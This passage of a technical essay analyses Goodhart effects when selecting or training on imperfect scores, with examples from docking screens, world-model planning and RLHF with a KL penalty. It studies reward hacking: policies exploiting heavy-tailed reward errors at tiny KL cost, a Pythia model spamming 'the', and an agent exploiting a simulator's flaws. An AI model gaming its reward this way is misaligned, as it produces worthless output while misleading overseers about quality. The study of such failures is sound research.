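In his example, true values are normal with standard deviation 1. The scorer's error is normal with standard deviation 2 for options worth between −1 and 1, and zero for all other options. This scorer is strictly more accurate than one that makes the same errors on every option, but it soon leads to a worse choice.

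| Threshold t | Mean value above t, error on every option | Mean value above t, error only between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 1.34 | 0.41 |

In the middle column, the mean grows without limit as t rises. In the last column it tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa thought, because a normal error still favours the best options within the noisy range. His main point still holds, since making errors smaller on the best options keeps the mean from growing beyond 1. If the noisy range ran from −2 to −1 instead, the limit would be −1, which is worse than a random pick.

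When the distribution of errors is the same for every option, excellent options reach the top partly because some of them are overrated too. If excellent options are scored accurately, they lose to ordinary options with inflated scores. Kwa concluded that hard selection succeeds here for the wrong reason, since it depends on good options being overrated as much as bad ones.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the harm can be unlimited even if the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value. In their example, every option is worth 0 or less, and −V is exponential with mean 1. The error at value v has a power-law tail that falls like

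x^(−(3 + 1/(1 − v))).

The tail exponent of the error is 4 at v = 0, 3.5 at v = −1 and 3.1 at v = −9, so worse options have errors with heavier tails. A small probability of a negative error keeps the mean error at zero, and rescaling makes the variance the same at every v. As selection gets stricter, the expected true value of the selected options tends to minus infinity. Someone who checked only the mean and variance of the errors at each v would conclude that the scorer treated good and bad options alike.

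However, the decline is very slow, because very bad options are exponentially rare and their errors have only slightly heavier tails than those of moderately bad options. By a rough calculation, the mean value falls in proportion to √(ln t), where t is the threshold. If the error has standard deviation 1, the threshold would have to exceed 10^40 before the mean reached −10. The example proves that no general lower bound exists, but no actual search would come close to such scores.

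A simulation in the same paper models a system that recommends content to a user and adjusts its recommendations according to whether the user asks for more or less of something. The user's tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen, and the score underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the score had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. The top-scoring algorithm scored 61,099 but had a true value of 986, while the best candidate had a true value of 56,539. The error depends on how each algorithm affects the user, so it isn't random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example suggestive and warn against treating it as compelling evidence about real systems.

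### When a lighter tail does more harm

With independent error, a lighter tail is better for the selector. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which it seems to be worse. True value is exponential with mean 1, and the error at value v satisfies

P(X > x | V = v) = exp(−v·((x/η)^q − 1)) for x ≥ η.

Averaged over all options, the error has the power-law tail (η/x)^q, but almost all the large errors belong to options with very little value. With η = 1 and q = 2, an option worth 0.01 has about a 37% chance of an error above 10, while for an option worth 1 the probability is about 10^(−43).

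Hard selection therefore drives expected value to 0, the worst value in the pool. For large t, they find that

E[V | U > t] ≈ (η/t)^q.

A larger q means a lighter tail, and it also makes the expected value fall faster as t rises.

To see why, consider the options with an error above x. The density of values, e^(−v), times the probability of such an error at value v, given earlier, is proportional to exp(−v·(x/η)^q), so these options' values are exponentially distributed with mean (η/x)^q. This mean equals the probability of an error above x in the whole pool. With a lighter tail, an error of a given size is rarer, and an option's value must be closer to zero for such an error to be likely.

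The same equality removes most of the paradox. The top 1 in a million options are worth about 0.000001 on average whether q is 2 or 3, although the threshold that selects them is about 1,000 when q is 2 and 100 when q is 3. A lighter tail does harm at a lower score, but someone who draws a million options is equally badly off either way.

The claim also fails at moderate scores, because the formula holds only for large t. With η = 1, the mean values are:

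| Threshold t | Mean value above t, q = 2 | Mean value above t, q = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 0.0010 |
| 30 | 0.0011 | 0.00004 |

At t = 10 the selector does much better with the lighter tail. Errors that large are so rare when q = 3 that about one in nine of the options above the threshold exceed it because their true value is nearly 9 or more. This group becomes negligible at higher thresholds.

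### Top performers who are not the most able

People's careers may show a similar pattern, because luck matters much more in some settings than in others. *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) studies settings in which performance is noisy and early success makes further success more likely. *A normative theory of luck* explains that, in their model, exceptional success tends to occur where this reinforcement is strongest. Early luck can outweigh merit there, so the most successful people may be less able than people with more modest success.

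Suppose performance is skill plus luck, both normally distributed with mean 0. Skill has a standard deviation of 1. Luck has a standard deviation of 0.5 for 95% of people and 5 for the other 5%, who work in settings where success leads to more success. Someone whose performance is 2 probably works in an ordinary setting and has an expected skill of about 1.5. Someone whose performance is 6 almost certainly works in a luck-driven setting and has an expected skill of about 0.2.

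In this example the star is still slightly better than average, because the setting, and therefore the error, is independent of skill. If less able people were more likely to enter luck-driven fields, or to take large risks in their own field, the stars could be below average. By contrast, *A normative theory of luck* describes two older models by March, from 1977 and 1991, in which expected merit probably just levels off above a certain level of success. In the 1977 model, competition has already removed everyone who isn't highly skilled, so the remaining differences mostly reflect luck. In the 1991 model, the winners are the people who took the largest risks.

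Forecasting is closer to the case of unequal spread. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) use a formal model to show that someone who correctly predicts an extreme event, such as a surprise hit, may be a poor forecaster. People with poor judgement can make wilder predictions, which are occasionally right. Suppose that good forecasters' predictions have a standard deviation of 1 around the consensus and poor forecasters' predictions have a standard deviation of 3. If neither group had any warning of a hit 4 units above the consensus, a poor forecaster would be about 400 times as likely as a good one to have predicted it. An employer who hired people for predicting the last big hit would mostly hire poor forecasters.

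How much this matters in a profession depends on how much the effect of luck varies from person to person. If luck affects everyone's results about equally and is roughly normally distributed, the top performers are still the best bet.

### When dependence helps

Thomas and Kwa advise anyone who relies on an evaluator to have a reason to believe that its errors are light-tailed, that training differs importantly from plain selection, or that the dependence between error and true value helps them. One reader replied that independence is so implausible that the advice about light tails is almost no use, and the case for relying on the evaluator has to rest on how training or dependence helps.

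Formal proofs are the essay's example of helpful dependence. A computer can check a correct formal proof efficiently, whereas an informal argument may be hard to judge even if it is right. If the checker is sound, an incorrect proof can't pass, however cleverly written. This limits errors on bad options, and large errors on good options do no harm.

The same thing can happen without a perfect checker. In the half-good, half-bad pool, suppose good options have heavy-tailed errors, which exceed x with probability (1 + x)^(−3), while worthless options have normal errors with standard deviation 1. Among options scoring above t = 4, 99.8% are good, compared with 66% when both kinds have the heavy-tailed errors. The tail of the errors on bad options makes the difference, but a plot of all errors together would show a heavy tail in both cases.

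Value and error can also have heavy tails for a shared reason. Another reader suggested elliptical distributions, whose contours of equal probability are ellipses, and said that with them an extreme score wouldn't be almost all value or almost all error. A mix of simple and complicated plans can produce such a distribution. Suppose value and error are independent and normal, with standard deviation 1 among simple plans and 10 among complicated ones. In each group, value makes up half of the score on average, so it does in the whole pool too. A plan that scores 20 is almost certainly complicated and is worth 10 on average. Value's average share of the score also stays fixed in any other mixture of scales, including those that make both tails heavy, as long as the ratio of value's spread to error's is the same in every group.

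The result depends heavily on that ratio. If the standard deviation for complicated plans were 10 for error but only 2 for value, a complicated plan that scored 20 would be worth about 0.8 on average, while a simple plan that scored 2 would be worth 1.

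## Errors found only among rare options: drug screening and planning with learned models

Some scorers are accurate on every option that anyone has checked but badly wrong about a small group that only a large search reaches. This problem is called extremal Goodhart. A modest test will probably miss these errors because they affect only a few unusual options, whereas it would reveal ordinary noise, which affects scores throughout the pool.

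In a hypothetical pool, 99.9% of the options have scores equal to their true values, which are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other 0.1% are worthless but score 1.1, higher than all the rest. Score and value still have a correlation of 0.99. The best-of-N winner is worthless if any of the N draws is one of these overrated options, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N.

| Draws (N) | Winner is worthless | Winner's mean true value |
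|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.01 |

The top-scoring option is best when it is chosen from 31 draws, and beyond about 700 draws it is worse than a random pick. This happens because the scorer overrates only worthless options, so its error depends on value. Error that was independent of value could never make the choice worse than random.

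### What a finite sample can rule out

For two scorers that differ only in the top fraction δ of their scores, Gui and colleagues also give a sharper form of the earlier N·δ bound. The expected values of the best-of-N winners differ by at most

(range of true values) · (1 − (1 − δ)^N).

The second factor is the probability that the winner comes from the top fraction δ, the only place where the scorers differ. No tighter bound holds in general. If the faulty options in the example were worth 1 instead of 0, the winner at N = 1,000 would be worth 0.63 more, which equals the bound.

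The bound shows that results from a finite pool can give almost no sign of a later decline. Suppose best-of-N, with values between 0 and 1, has improved steadily for every N up to 1,000. Spoiling only the top 1 in 100,000 scores would change none of those results by more than 0.01, but with a million draws, nearly every winner would come from the spoiled part. Gui and colleagues show that such a scorer exists for any pool size and any margin of accuracy, and that its choices can eventually be no better than the pool average. Someone who knows from another source how the errors behave, such as from a physical limit on their size, can still extrapolate.

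Random checks give weaker assurance than people might expect. If 10,000 randomly chosen options all have accurate scores, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 are faulty. At that rate, a faulty option would win 3% of the time at N = 100 but 95% of the time at N = 10,000. To keep the risk below 5% with random checks alone, we would need about 60 checks for every option drawn.

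Checking the top scorers takes far fewer checks than random sampling. In the example, a pool of 10,000 contains about ten faulty options, and they have the ten highest scores. Checking the top ten would expose a defect that 1,000 random checks would miss more than a third of the time. But checking the top of one pool can't reveal a defect so rare that no option in the pool has it.

### Rare noise or a faulty region?

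Rare errors can also be random, as in the earlier pool where one error in a million came from a power-law tail and the rest were normal. Gui and colleagues prove that very hard selection ends up no better than a random pick, however small the share η of power-law errors, because those errors produce nearly all the extreme scores.

As with a faulty region, rare errors are unlikely to change the winner while N is small compared with 1/η. Given the same N options, this scorer and a version without the rare errors pick the same winner unless a rare error hits at least one option. The probability that their choices differ is therefore at most 1 − (1 − η)^N. This is the earlier bound with η in place of δ, and it holds whatever the rare errors look like.

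Whether we call a failure regressional or extremal can therefore depend on how we describe the options. Suppose a program gives one molecule in a million a score that is far too good. A chemist who sees only the scores would probably call these errors heavy-tailed noise. Another chemist, who discovers that the program misplaced a hydrogen atom on each of those molecules, would describe the same errors as a failure on a particular kind of molecule.

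The remedy still depends on the cause of the error. Scoring an option again reveals a random error but not a flaw in the program's method. Dealing with a flaw requires a different method or a rule that excludes the affected options.

### Docking billions of molecules

Many drugs work by binding to a protein, often in a pocket on its surface. A docking program tries a molecule in thousands of positions and many shapes inside the pocket and uses an approximate formula to estimate how well it fits. Most of the molecules are entries in a library of compounds that a supplier could make to order but hasn't made yet, so chemists can check the program only by having a few made and testing whether they bind. A molecule that binds measurably is called a hit, and the hit rate is the share of tested molecules that are hits.

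Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, studied how the top of the ranking changes as libraries grow. Readily available libraries had expanded from 3.5 million molecules in 2016 to over 29 billion. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* gives a more recent figure of close to 100 billion, and notes that researchers usually consider only the top 0.01% or 0.001% of a screen, or less.

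Lyu and colleagues docked 344 million molecules against the D4 dopamine receptor, over 1.3 billion against a protein called the σ2 receptor, and over 1.6 billion against a serotonin receptor. They drew random subsets of increasing size, from 100,000 molecules to a billion where possible, and looked at the 5,000 best scores in each. These scores improved by a roughly constant amount each time the subset grew tenfold, with no sign of levelling off.

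An exponential tail would produce a constant gain per tenfold increase, but the gain could come from better molecules or from larger errors.

The very best score improved faster than the rest. Lyu and colleagues inspected the molecules responsible and found that they scored well because of gaps in the scoring formula, not because they fit the protein unusually well. In the screen of 1.3 billion molecules against σ2, the program had docked over 98% of the top 100 as the wrong tautomer, a form of the molecule with a hydrogen atom in the wrong place. Such artefacts were almost absent beyond the top 100,000 molecules.

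The top 100 out of 1.3 billion molecules is about one in 13 million. A random library of a million molecules would have only about a 7% chance of containing any of them, so a chemist using libraries of that older size would rarely have encountered one.

Lyu and colleagues distinguish these artefacts from ordinary decoys, molecules whose scores are somewhat too good because the formula is approximate. Artefacts are rare and concentrated at the top of the ranking, unlike decoys, which are common throughout it. The distinction is close to the one between extremal and regressional Goodhart, and a docking screen has both problems.

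Fixing the formula after each discovery has limited benefit, because the artefacts differ between proteins. For D4, they were mostly molecules forced into strained shapes. For σ2, the program also underestimated the energy needed to strip water from some molecules. Control tests before a screen usually include too few molecules to reveal such problems. For the serotonin receptor, Lyu and colleagues used 2,050 decoys. If one molecule in 100,000 is an artefact, a set of that size would contain none about 98% of the time. They also ran a set of 1.2 million, which would contain about a dozen at that rate, but they used it to check that known binders still ranked near the top.

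### Hit rates in the laboratory

Better scores are useful only if they lead to more hits. In 2019, Lyu and another team published a screen of 138 million molecules against D4. According to the review *G protein-coupled receptors*, they found a hit rate of 24%, and hit rates fell almost steadily as scores got worse. From this curve, they estimated that one in 873 molecules in the library would bind at a concentration of 1 micromolar or less. The review reports 30 molecules active below that concentration. *Breakthroughs in Medicinal Chemistry* reports that 549 were tested, so at least 5% of those tested were this potent, nearly fifty times the estimated rate for a random pick.

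However, tests of about 500 molecules from across the score range for both D4 and σ2 showed that the hit rate follows an S-shaped curve, rising with the score and then leveling off. Larger libraries contain more molecules on this plateau, and more chemically distinct ones. This helps a chemist who wants many different starting points, even if the highest-scoring molecule on the plateau is no more likely to bind than the rest.

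*The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) supports the same conclusion for AmpC, an enzyme that bacteria use to resist antibiotics. The researchers screened 1.7 billion molecules and tested 1,521 of them. The hit rate was twice that of an earlier screen of 99 million molecules, and it improved steadily with score. They also found fifty times as many inhibitors, but they had tested 35 times as many molecules.

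The doubling is uncertain because the earlier screen tested only 44 molecules. Five were hits, a rate of 11%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 25%, so the true rate could already have been twice as high. When the researchers took smaller samples from their 1,521 results, the hit rate stabilized only once the samples included several hundred molecules.

*Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* has a similar weakness. Its library of 2.6 billion molecules gave more potent binders and higher hit rates among the best-scoring molecules than a library of 7 million. But the researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library, which they acknowledge was too few.

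Hit rates can improve with score even if artefacts fill the top 100, because chemists don't simply test the highest-scoring molecules. In the earlier AmpC screen, they grouped the top million molecules by structure, chose 51 with different cores, and managed to make 44 of them. The measured hit rates therefore reflect docking combined with further choices, and are weak evidence of what would happen if someone just took the top scorer. These experiments also measure how often molecules with a given score bind, which a selector needs to know, but they don't directly measure the tail of the error.

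### Finding the artefacts

The simplest remedy that Lyu and colleagues propose is to take some candidates from below the very top ranks. Suppose that one molecule in 100,000 is an artefact and that artefacts outscore everything else. A library of a million molecules contains ten artefacts, which take up a tenth of the top 100. A library of a billion contains 10,000, which fill the top 100. If the chemists instead take 20 molecules from each of five bands (ranks 1–100, 101–1,000 and so on, up to a million), artefacts fill only the first three bands, and 40 of the 100 molecules are genuine candidates.

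In a simulation where the scores of artefacts and other molecules overlapped, spreading the choices in this way cut the share of artefacts among molecules chosen from large libraries from 100% to between 25% and 50%. Spreading the choices does not help avoid ordinary decoys. It should lose few binders if hit rates have already levelled off, because molecules in the lower bands are then about as likely to bind as those at the top.

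The same remedy works in the example at the start of this section. Picking at random from the top 5% of scores gives a worthless option 2% of the time, and the mean true value is 0.96. That beats best-of-N at every N, and it doesn't get worse as the pool grows.

Another approach is to rescore the top molecules with a method that makes different mistakes. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) tests this on AmpC, using more detailed calculations of how water affects binding and how much energy binding releases. The researchers had 128 high-ranking molecules made and tested, including 39 that the calculations had flagged as likely artefacts. None of the 39 detectably inhibited the enzyme, while 57% of the other 89 did.

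Without the filter, the hit rate would have been about 40%. None of the 39 flagged molecules was a hit, but the true hit rate among flagged molecules could still be up to about 7%, so the filter may discard a few good ones. Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024) compares the approach to laboratory practice, where experienced researchers combine several physical methods so that an artefact in one doesn't mislead them.

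*Shape-Based Virtual Screening of a Billion-Compound Library Identifies Mycobacterial Lipoamide Dehydrogenase Inhibitors* reports an even sharper separation, but on fewer hits. Of 88 molecules already tested against a bacterial enzyme, six were real hits, and neither the docking score nor a molecular-shape score distinguished them from the rest. A detailed energy calculation ranked all six among its top 12, which a random ranking would do less than one time in 500,000. However, the researchers ran the calculation after they knew the results, so it is weaker evidence than the AmpC test, where the predictions came first.

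The two methods need to fail on different molecules, just as the language-model judges needed to make different mistakes. If each method wrongly favours one molecule in 100,000 and the failures are independent, both will wrongly favour only one molecule in 10 billion. If they share a wrong assumption, such as the wrong tautomer for a molecule, the second method may also favour the molecules it was meant to screen out.

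More data for studying such failures is now public. In *virtual screening validated*, medchemash describes a database from the group behind many of these screens, with scores for 6.3 billion docked molecules and laboratory results for 3,729. Chemists tested about one molecule for every 1.7 million docked, so most of what is known about extreme scores still depends on which molecules they chose to test.

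### Planning with a learned model

Planning can create the same problem even without a library of options. A learned world model is a network trained on recorded experience to predict what follows each action. A planner uses the model to simulate many sequences of actions, then carries out the one with the highest predicted reward.

The number of possible sequences grows so fast with length that choosing even a short plan can mean picking the top scorer from a very large number of candidates. Suppose four actions are available at each step, every sequence leads to a different situation, and one prediction in 10,000 is badly wrong in the plan's favour.

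| Steps planned ahead | Plans compared | Predictions used | Chance that at least one is badly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 84 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1,364 | 13% |
| 7 | 16,384 | 21,844 | 89% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,398,100 | over 99.9% |

If these mistakes are larger than the real differences between plans, the planner will choose a plan that relies on one whenever such a plan exists. The model would be 99.99% accurate on a test of single predictions, and planning three steps ahead would usually go well. Planning ten steps ahead would almost always fail, although looking further ahead would help with a perfect model.

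David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber ran into this problem in *World Models* (2018). They trained a network to imitate a video game in which the player dodges fireballs, then trained an agent entirely inside it. With the network's randomness set low, the agent survived for about 2,100 time steps in the imitation but only about 190 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent acting at random. In some runs, it found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing.

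Making the imitation more random helped, probably because the agent could no longer rely on the imitation's flaws. At the best setting, the agent survived for about 920 steps in the imitation and 1,090 in the real game. With more randomness than that, it did worse in both. The experiment shows how far predicted and true performance can diverge. It doesn't show how strong the search had to be before the agent began to exploit the flaws, because it varied the imitation's randomness and not the strength of the search.

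El-Mhamdi and Hoang raise a related objection to testing algorithms on fixed datasets. An algorithm that changes its surroundings can create situations that the data don't contain. In finance, for example, trades move prices. A model of past prices may predict the result of a small purchase well, but a planner might use it to recommend buying half the shares in a company, a trade unlike any in the data. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, without measuring it, that feedback between an algorithm and its surroundings might even give the gap between tested and actual performance a heavy tail.

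One remedy is to carry out the chosen plans, record what happens and retrain the model on the results. This checks the model's predictions for the plans the planner chooses, much as drug screeners test the top-ranked molecules. It works well in a game, where a failed plan does little harm, but is much less attractive when a single bad plan could bankrupt a company.

### When the score leaves something out

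Selection can also do harm when the scorer is right about everything it measures. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell assume that people care about several things, that all of these draw on limited resources, and that the score counts only some of them. They argue that an optimiser that pushes the score high enough will then take resources from everything the score leaves out.

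Imagine a school that divides 30 hours a week between maths, reading and music. Let the benefit of each subject be the square root of its hours, and let the score count only maths and reading. If the school starts with 5 hours of maths, 5 of reading and 20 of music, the total benefit is 8.9. Moving hours from music equally to maths and reading raises the total benefit to 9.5, when each subject has 10 hours. Moving more hours still raises the score but lowers the total benefit, which falls to 7.7 when music has no hours left.

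As in the other cases, selection helps first and harms later, but a larger test sample wouldn't solve the problem here, because the score measures maths and reading accurately throughout. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that it helps to optimise gradually and change what the score counts along the way. In the school example, someone could add music to the score once music had fallen to 10 hours.

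Their argument holds only if every improvement uses up something else of value. That is true once the school is using all its time well, but many schools aren't. If five of the 30 hours went on moving between classrooms, a better timetable could give them to maths without taking anything from music.

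## Training with a penalty for straying from the starting model

Besides picking the best of several finished answers, developers train language models to write answers that score well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and training adjusts the language model to raise the reward model's score. Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning a rule that gives every possible answer a probability. A reward model is most reliable on answers like those it learned from, so the training also penalises the policy for moving away from the model it started as. It tries to maximise

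E[U] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where π is the policy, π₀ is the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln[π(y)/π₀(y)],

summed over all answers y and measured in nats. An answer that has become ten times as likely adds ln 10, or about 2.3, times its new probability.

Kwa and colleagues find that this penalty doesn't limit the damage that heavy-tailed errors in the score can do, however large β is.

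### Huge scores at almost no cost

The first theorem applies to any heavy-tailed score with a finite mean under the starting model. For any target, however high, and any positive limit on KL divergence, however small, there is a distribution whose mean score is above the target and whose divergence from the starting model is within the limit.

To build one, pick a high threshold t and a constant c. Raise the total probability of scores above t to c/t, scale down the probability of all other scores to make room, and leave the relative odds within each group alone. Scores above t average more than t, so the change adds at least about c to the mean. Its cost is

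(c/t) · ln[(c/t)/P(U > t)] + (1 − c/t) · ln[(1 − c/t)/P(U ≤ t)].

The second term vanishes as t grows. The first is at most (c/t)·ln[1/P(U > t)] once t exceeds c. By the definition of a heavy tail, for every λ > 0 that logarithm eventually stays below λt, so the first term eventually stays below cλ. The penalty therefore tends to zero, while the gain of c remains.

Suppose scores have the tail x^(−3) for x above 1, and c = 1:

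| Threshold t | Probability of a score above t, before | After | Rise in mean score | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1.34 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1.48 | 0.082 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1.50 | 0.013 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in a million | 1.50 | 0.00003 |

Raising the mean of a standard normal by m takes m²/2 nats, so raising it by 1 takes 0.5 nats. With the power law, we can also let c grow. At t = 1,000,000 and c = 1,000, raising the mean score by about 1,500 takes 0.034 nats. The same rise would take over a million nats if the score were normal.

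A language model doesn't choose its score directly, because it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Kwa and colleagues' third theorem shows that it can still produce the desired distribution of scores. Multiplying the probability of each complete text by a factor that depends only on its score, as in the construction, gives a new distribution over texts. The policy chooses each next token with the probability it has under this distribution, given the text so far. It then produces each complete text with exactly the desired probability, and its KL divergence over whole texts equals the divergence between the two score distributions. This works because adding a token has a predictable result and the score depends only on the finished text.

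With a heavy-tailed score, then, the training objective has no maximum at any β. For every policy there is another that does better.

### What happens to true value

Kwa and colleagues' second theorem shows that a small KL divergence does restrict expected true value if true value, V, is light-tailed under the starting policy. Reweighting each option by e^(λV), for some λ, changes the mean of V by a given amount with the least divergence. When V is light-tailed, even this reweighting requires a nonzero divergence for any given change, so expected true value returns to its starting level as the divergence tends to zero.

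*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that if a quantity's tails are no heavier than those of a normal with variance σ², no policy can raise its mean by more than √(2σ²·KL). The paper applies this bound to the reward, but it also holds for true value. If true values are standard normal, the policy that gains 1.5 points of score for 0.013 nats can change expected true value by at most 0.16, and the policy that gains 1,500 points can change it by at most 0.26.

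Unlike the theorems on selection above a threshold, these results don't assume that error is independent of value. They require only that value is light-tailed and that the error makes the score heavy-tailed. If value is also heavy-tailed, its mean could rise or fall enormously even when the KL divergence is small.

With t = 1,000 and c = 1, such a policy behaves like the starting model 999 times out of 1,000. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a companion essay to the paper, points out that an observer might therefore be unable to distinguish the two by their answers.

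### Light-tailed error

When the score's tail falls faster than every exponential, the objective has a single best policy, and we can write it down. Let π* be the starting policy with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(U/β) and the total scaled back to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

E[U] − β·KL(π‖π₀) = β·ln E₀[e^(U/β)] − β·KL(π‖π*),

where E₀ is the average under the starting policy. The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, and KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is π = π*.

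Now suppose that V and X are independent. Since e^(U/β) = e^(V/β)·e^(X/β), the reweighting acts on value and error separately, and

E[V] under π* = E₀[V·e^(V/β)] / E₀[e^(V/β)].

At a given β, the policy is as good as one trained on true value itself, but it diverges further from the starting model because it also raises the error, X. If value and error are both standard normal, the trained policy has a mean true value of 1/β and a divergence of 1/β² nats, twice the divergence needed to reach the same value with a perfect score.

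As β falls, expected true value rises. Its rate of increase with respect to 1/β equals the variance of V under the trained policy. If V has no upper bound, expected true value rises without limit, which is Kwa and colleagues' fourth theorem. In the half-good, half-bad pool, the share of good answers is e^(1/β)/(1 + e^(1/β)), or 73% at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.5 and 99.3% at β = 0.2.

Even when errors are light-tailed, training with a weak penalty can do far worse than no training if the errors aren't independent of quality. In the earlier version of that pool, normal errors had standard deviation 1 for good options and 2 for worthless ones. The odds that the trained policy gives a good answer are then e^(1/β − 3/(2β²)) to 1. As the penalty weakens, the share of good answers rises from 50% without training to 54% at β = 3, then falls to 50% at β = 1.5, 38% at β = 1 and 2% at β = 0.5.

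### The theorem fails for exponential error

Kwa and colleagues state the fourth theorem for light-tailed value and error. Exponential tails count as light, but the theorem doesn't hold for them.

The formula for π* needs E₀[e^(U/β)] to be finite. If the error is exponential with mean 1/b, this average is infinite whenever β is 1/b or less. In the construction with c/t, an exponential tail e^(−bt) gives a divergence from the starting model of about (c/t)·bt = cb nats, however large t is. Each extra point of mean score therefore adds about b nats of divergence, which increases the penalty by βb. If βb is less than 1, the policy can keep raising its mean score by more than the penalty increases, so no best policy exists. The published proof assumes that one does.

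In the half-good, half-bad pool with exponential errors of mean 1, lowering β towards 1 raises the share of good answers towards 73%, the same ceiling that best-of-N reaches. If values are instead exponential with rate 2 and errors exponential with rate 1, the expected true value is 1/(2 − 1/β). It rises from 0.5 towards 1 as β falls to 1, and hard selection on the score also levelled off at 1. Below β = 1 there is no optimum, so the theorem's limit, in which β falls to zero and value grows without bound, doesn't exist.

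The theorem holds if the tails of both value and error fall faster than every exponential. Kwa and colleagues impose nearly the same condition on the error in their threshold theorem for light tails.

### Would training find such a policy?

The heavy-tailed result proves that bad policies with excellent scores exist. Kwa and colleagues point out that this doesn't show training would find one, because many other policies also score very well. They think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both grow without limit during training, in which case true value might grow too.

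Training also faces a practical obstacle, because it usually learns from answers the policy has written. In the example with t = 1,000, the starting model produces a score above 1,000 once in a billion answers, so ten million samples would have about a 1% chance of including such a score. Training might still reach such scores through smaller errors, each making the next more likely.

A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* argued that a model would have to encounter extreme scores during training to learn from them, and that developers could easily spot such outliers. The reply agreed, and changed a claim that detection was impossible to say that it was "difficult". It still raised a concern about future training methods, under which a model might seek high scores in situations it had never met in training, or learn in ways that people can't inspect. This concern is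 speculative, as the reply more or less admitted. The commenter seems right about present methods, provided that someone looks at the outliers.

Kwa and colleagues do expect trouble in some setups, such as a fixed limit on the KL divergence, or a β that training keeps adjusting to hit a target divergence, as in an influential early paper on RLHF. They imagine a policy that can change the quality of its answers, how often it exploits errors, and how large those errors are. Once the errors are huge, exploiting them slightly more often raises the score far more than better answers would.

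Suppose true quality has a standard normal distribution, the error is independent of quality and exceeds x with a probability that falls as x^(−3), and the policy's KL divergence from the starting model is limited to 0.5 nats. Using the whole allowance to raise quality increases the mean score by 1 point, while using it all to make errors above 1,000 more likely increases the mean score by about 46 points. An even split adds about 25 points, of which only 0.7 come from quality. The policy that maximises the score therefore uses almost none of the allowance to raise quality.

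Another setup applies a bounded function to the average score, so that very high averages bring almost no extra benefit. The policy can then get close to the maximum benefit while barely diverging from the starting model, and nearly optimal policies have true value close to the starting level. Bounding each individual score instead, as clipping does, prevents this problem, because an answer given one time in 1,000 then can't add much to the average.

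Kwa and colleagues also tested the heavy-tailed case by training Pythia 1B, a small language model. They treated a reward model's output as true value and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. Training adjusted β to aim for a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text with rather more "the"s than usual. Later, its answers contained enormous numbers of them, and the score passed a billion. The heavy tail was artificial, and clipping the rewards would have prevented this outcome. Still, the experiment shows that ordinary training can find such an error despite the penalty when the error is this easy to reach by small steps.

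### A penalty that heavy tails can't evade so cheaply

The KL penalty stays small in this construction because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become. At t = 1,000, the policy makes extreme scores a million times as likely, but ln(1,000,000) is only about 14, and this applies to one answer in 1,000.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose penalising the Rényi divergence instead. For an order α above 1 it is

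D_α(π‖π₀) = ln( Σ π(y)·[π(y)/π₀(y)]^(α−1) ) / (α − 1).

Rényi divergence averages a power of the ratio between the policy's and the starting model's probabilities, whereas KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. It approaches KL as its order α falls to 1. At order 2, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.013 nats has a Rényi divergence of 6.9 nats. With t = 1,000,000 and c = 1, the Rényi divergence rises to 13.8 nats, while the KL divergence is almost zero.

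Zhang and colleagues assume that the score's tail falls at least as fast as e^(−(x/K)^θ), for some scale K and θ above zero. Normal tails have θ = 2, exponential tails have θ = 1, and tails with θ below 1 are heavy. They prove a limit on how much any policy can raise the mean score if its Rényi divergence from the starting model is at most D. For large D, this limit grows roughly like D^(1/θ). The assumption covers some heavy tails, but not log-normals or power laws such as the example's x^(−3) tail.

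A simpler argument covers many heavy-tailed scores at order 2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean score can rise by at most σ·√(e^D − 1), where σ is the score's standard deviation under the starting policy and D is the order-2 Rényi divergence from that policy. For the x^(−3) tail, an order-2 divergence of 0.013 nats allows a rise of at most 0.1, compared with 1.5 for the same KL divergence. The bound requires finite variance, which a tail of x^(−1.5) doesn't have. With that tail, the earlier construction works again, and its order-2 divergence tends to zero.

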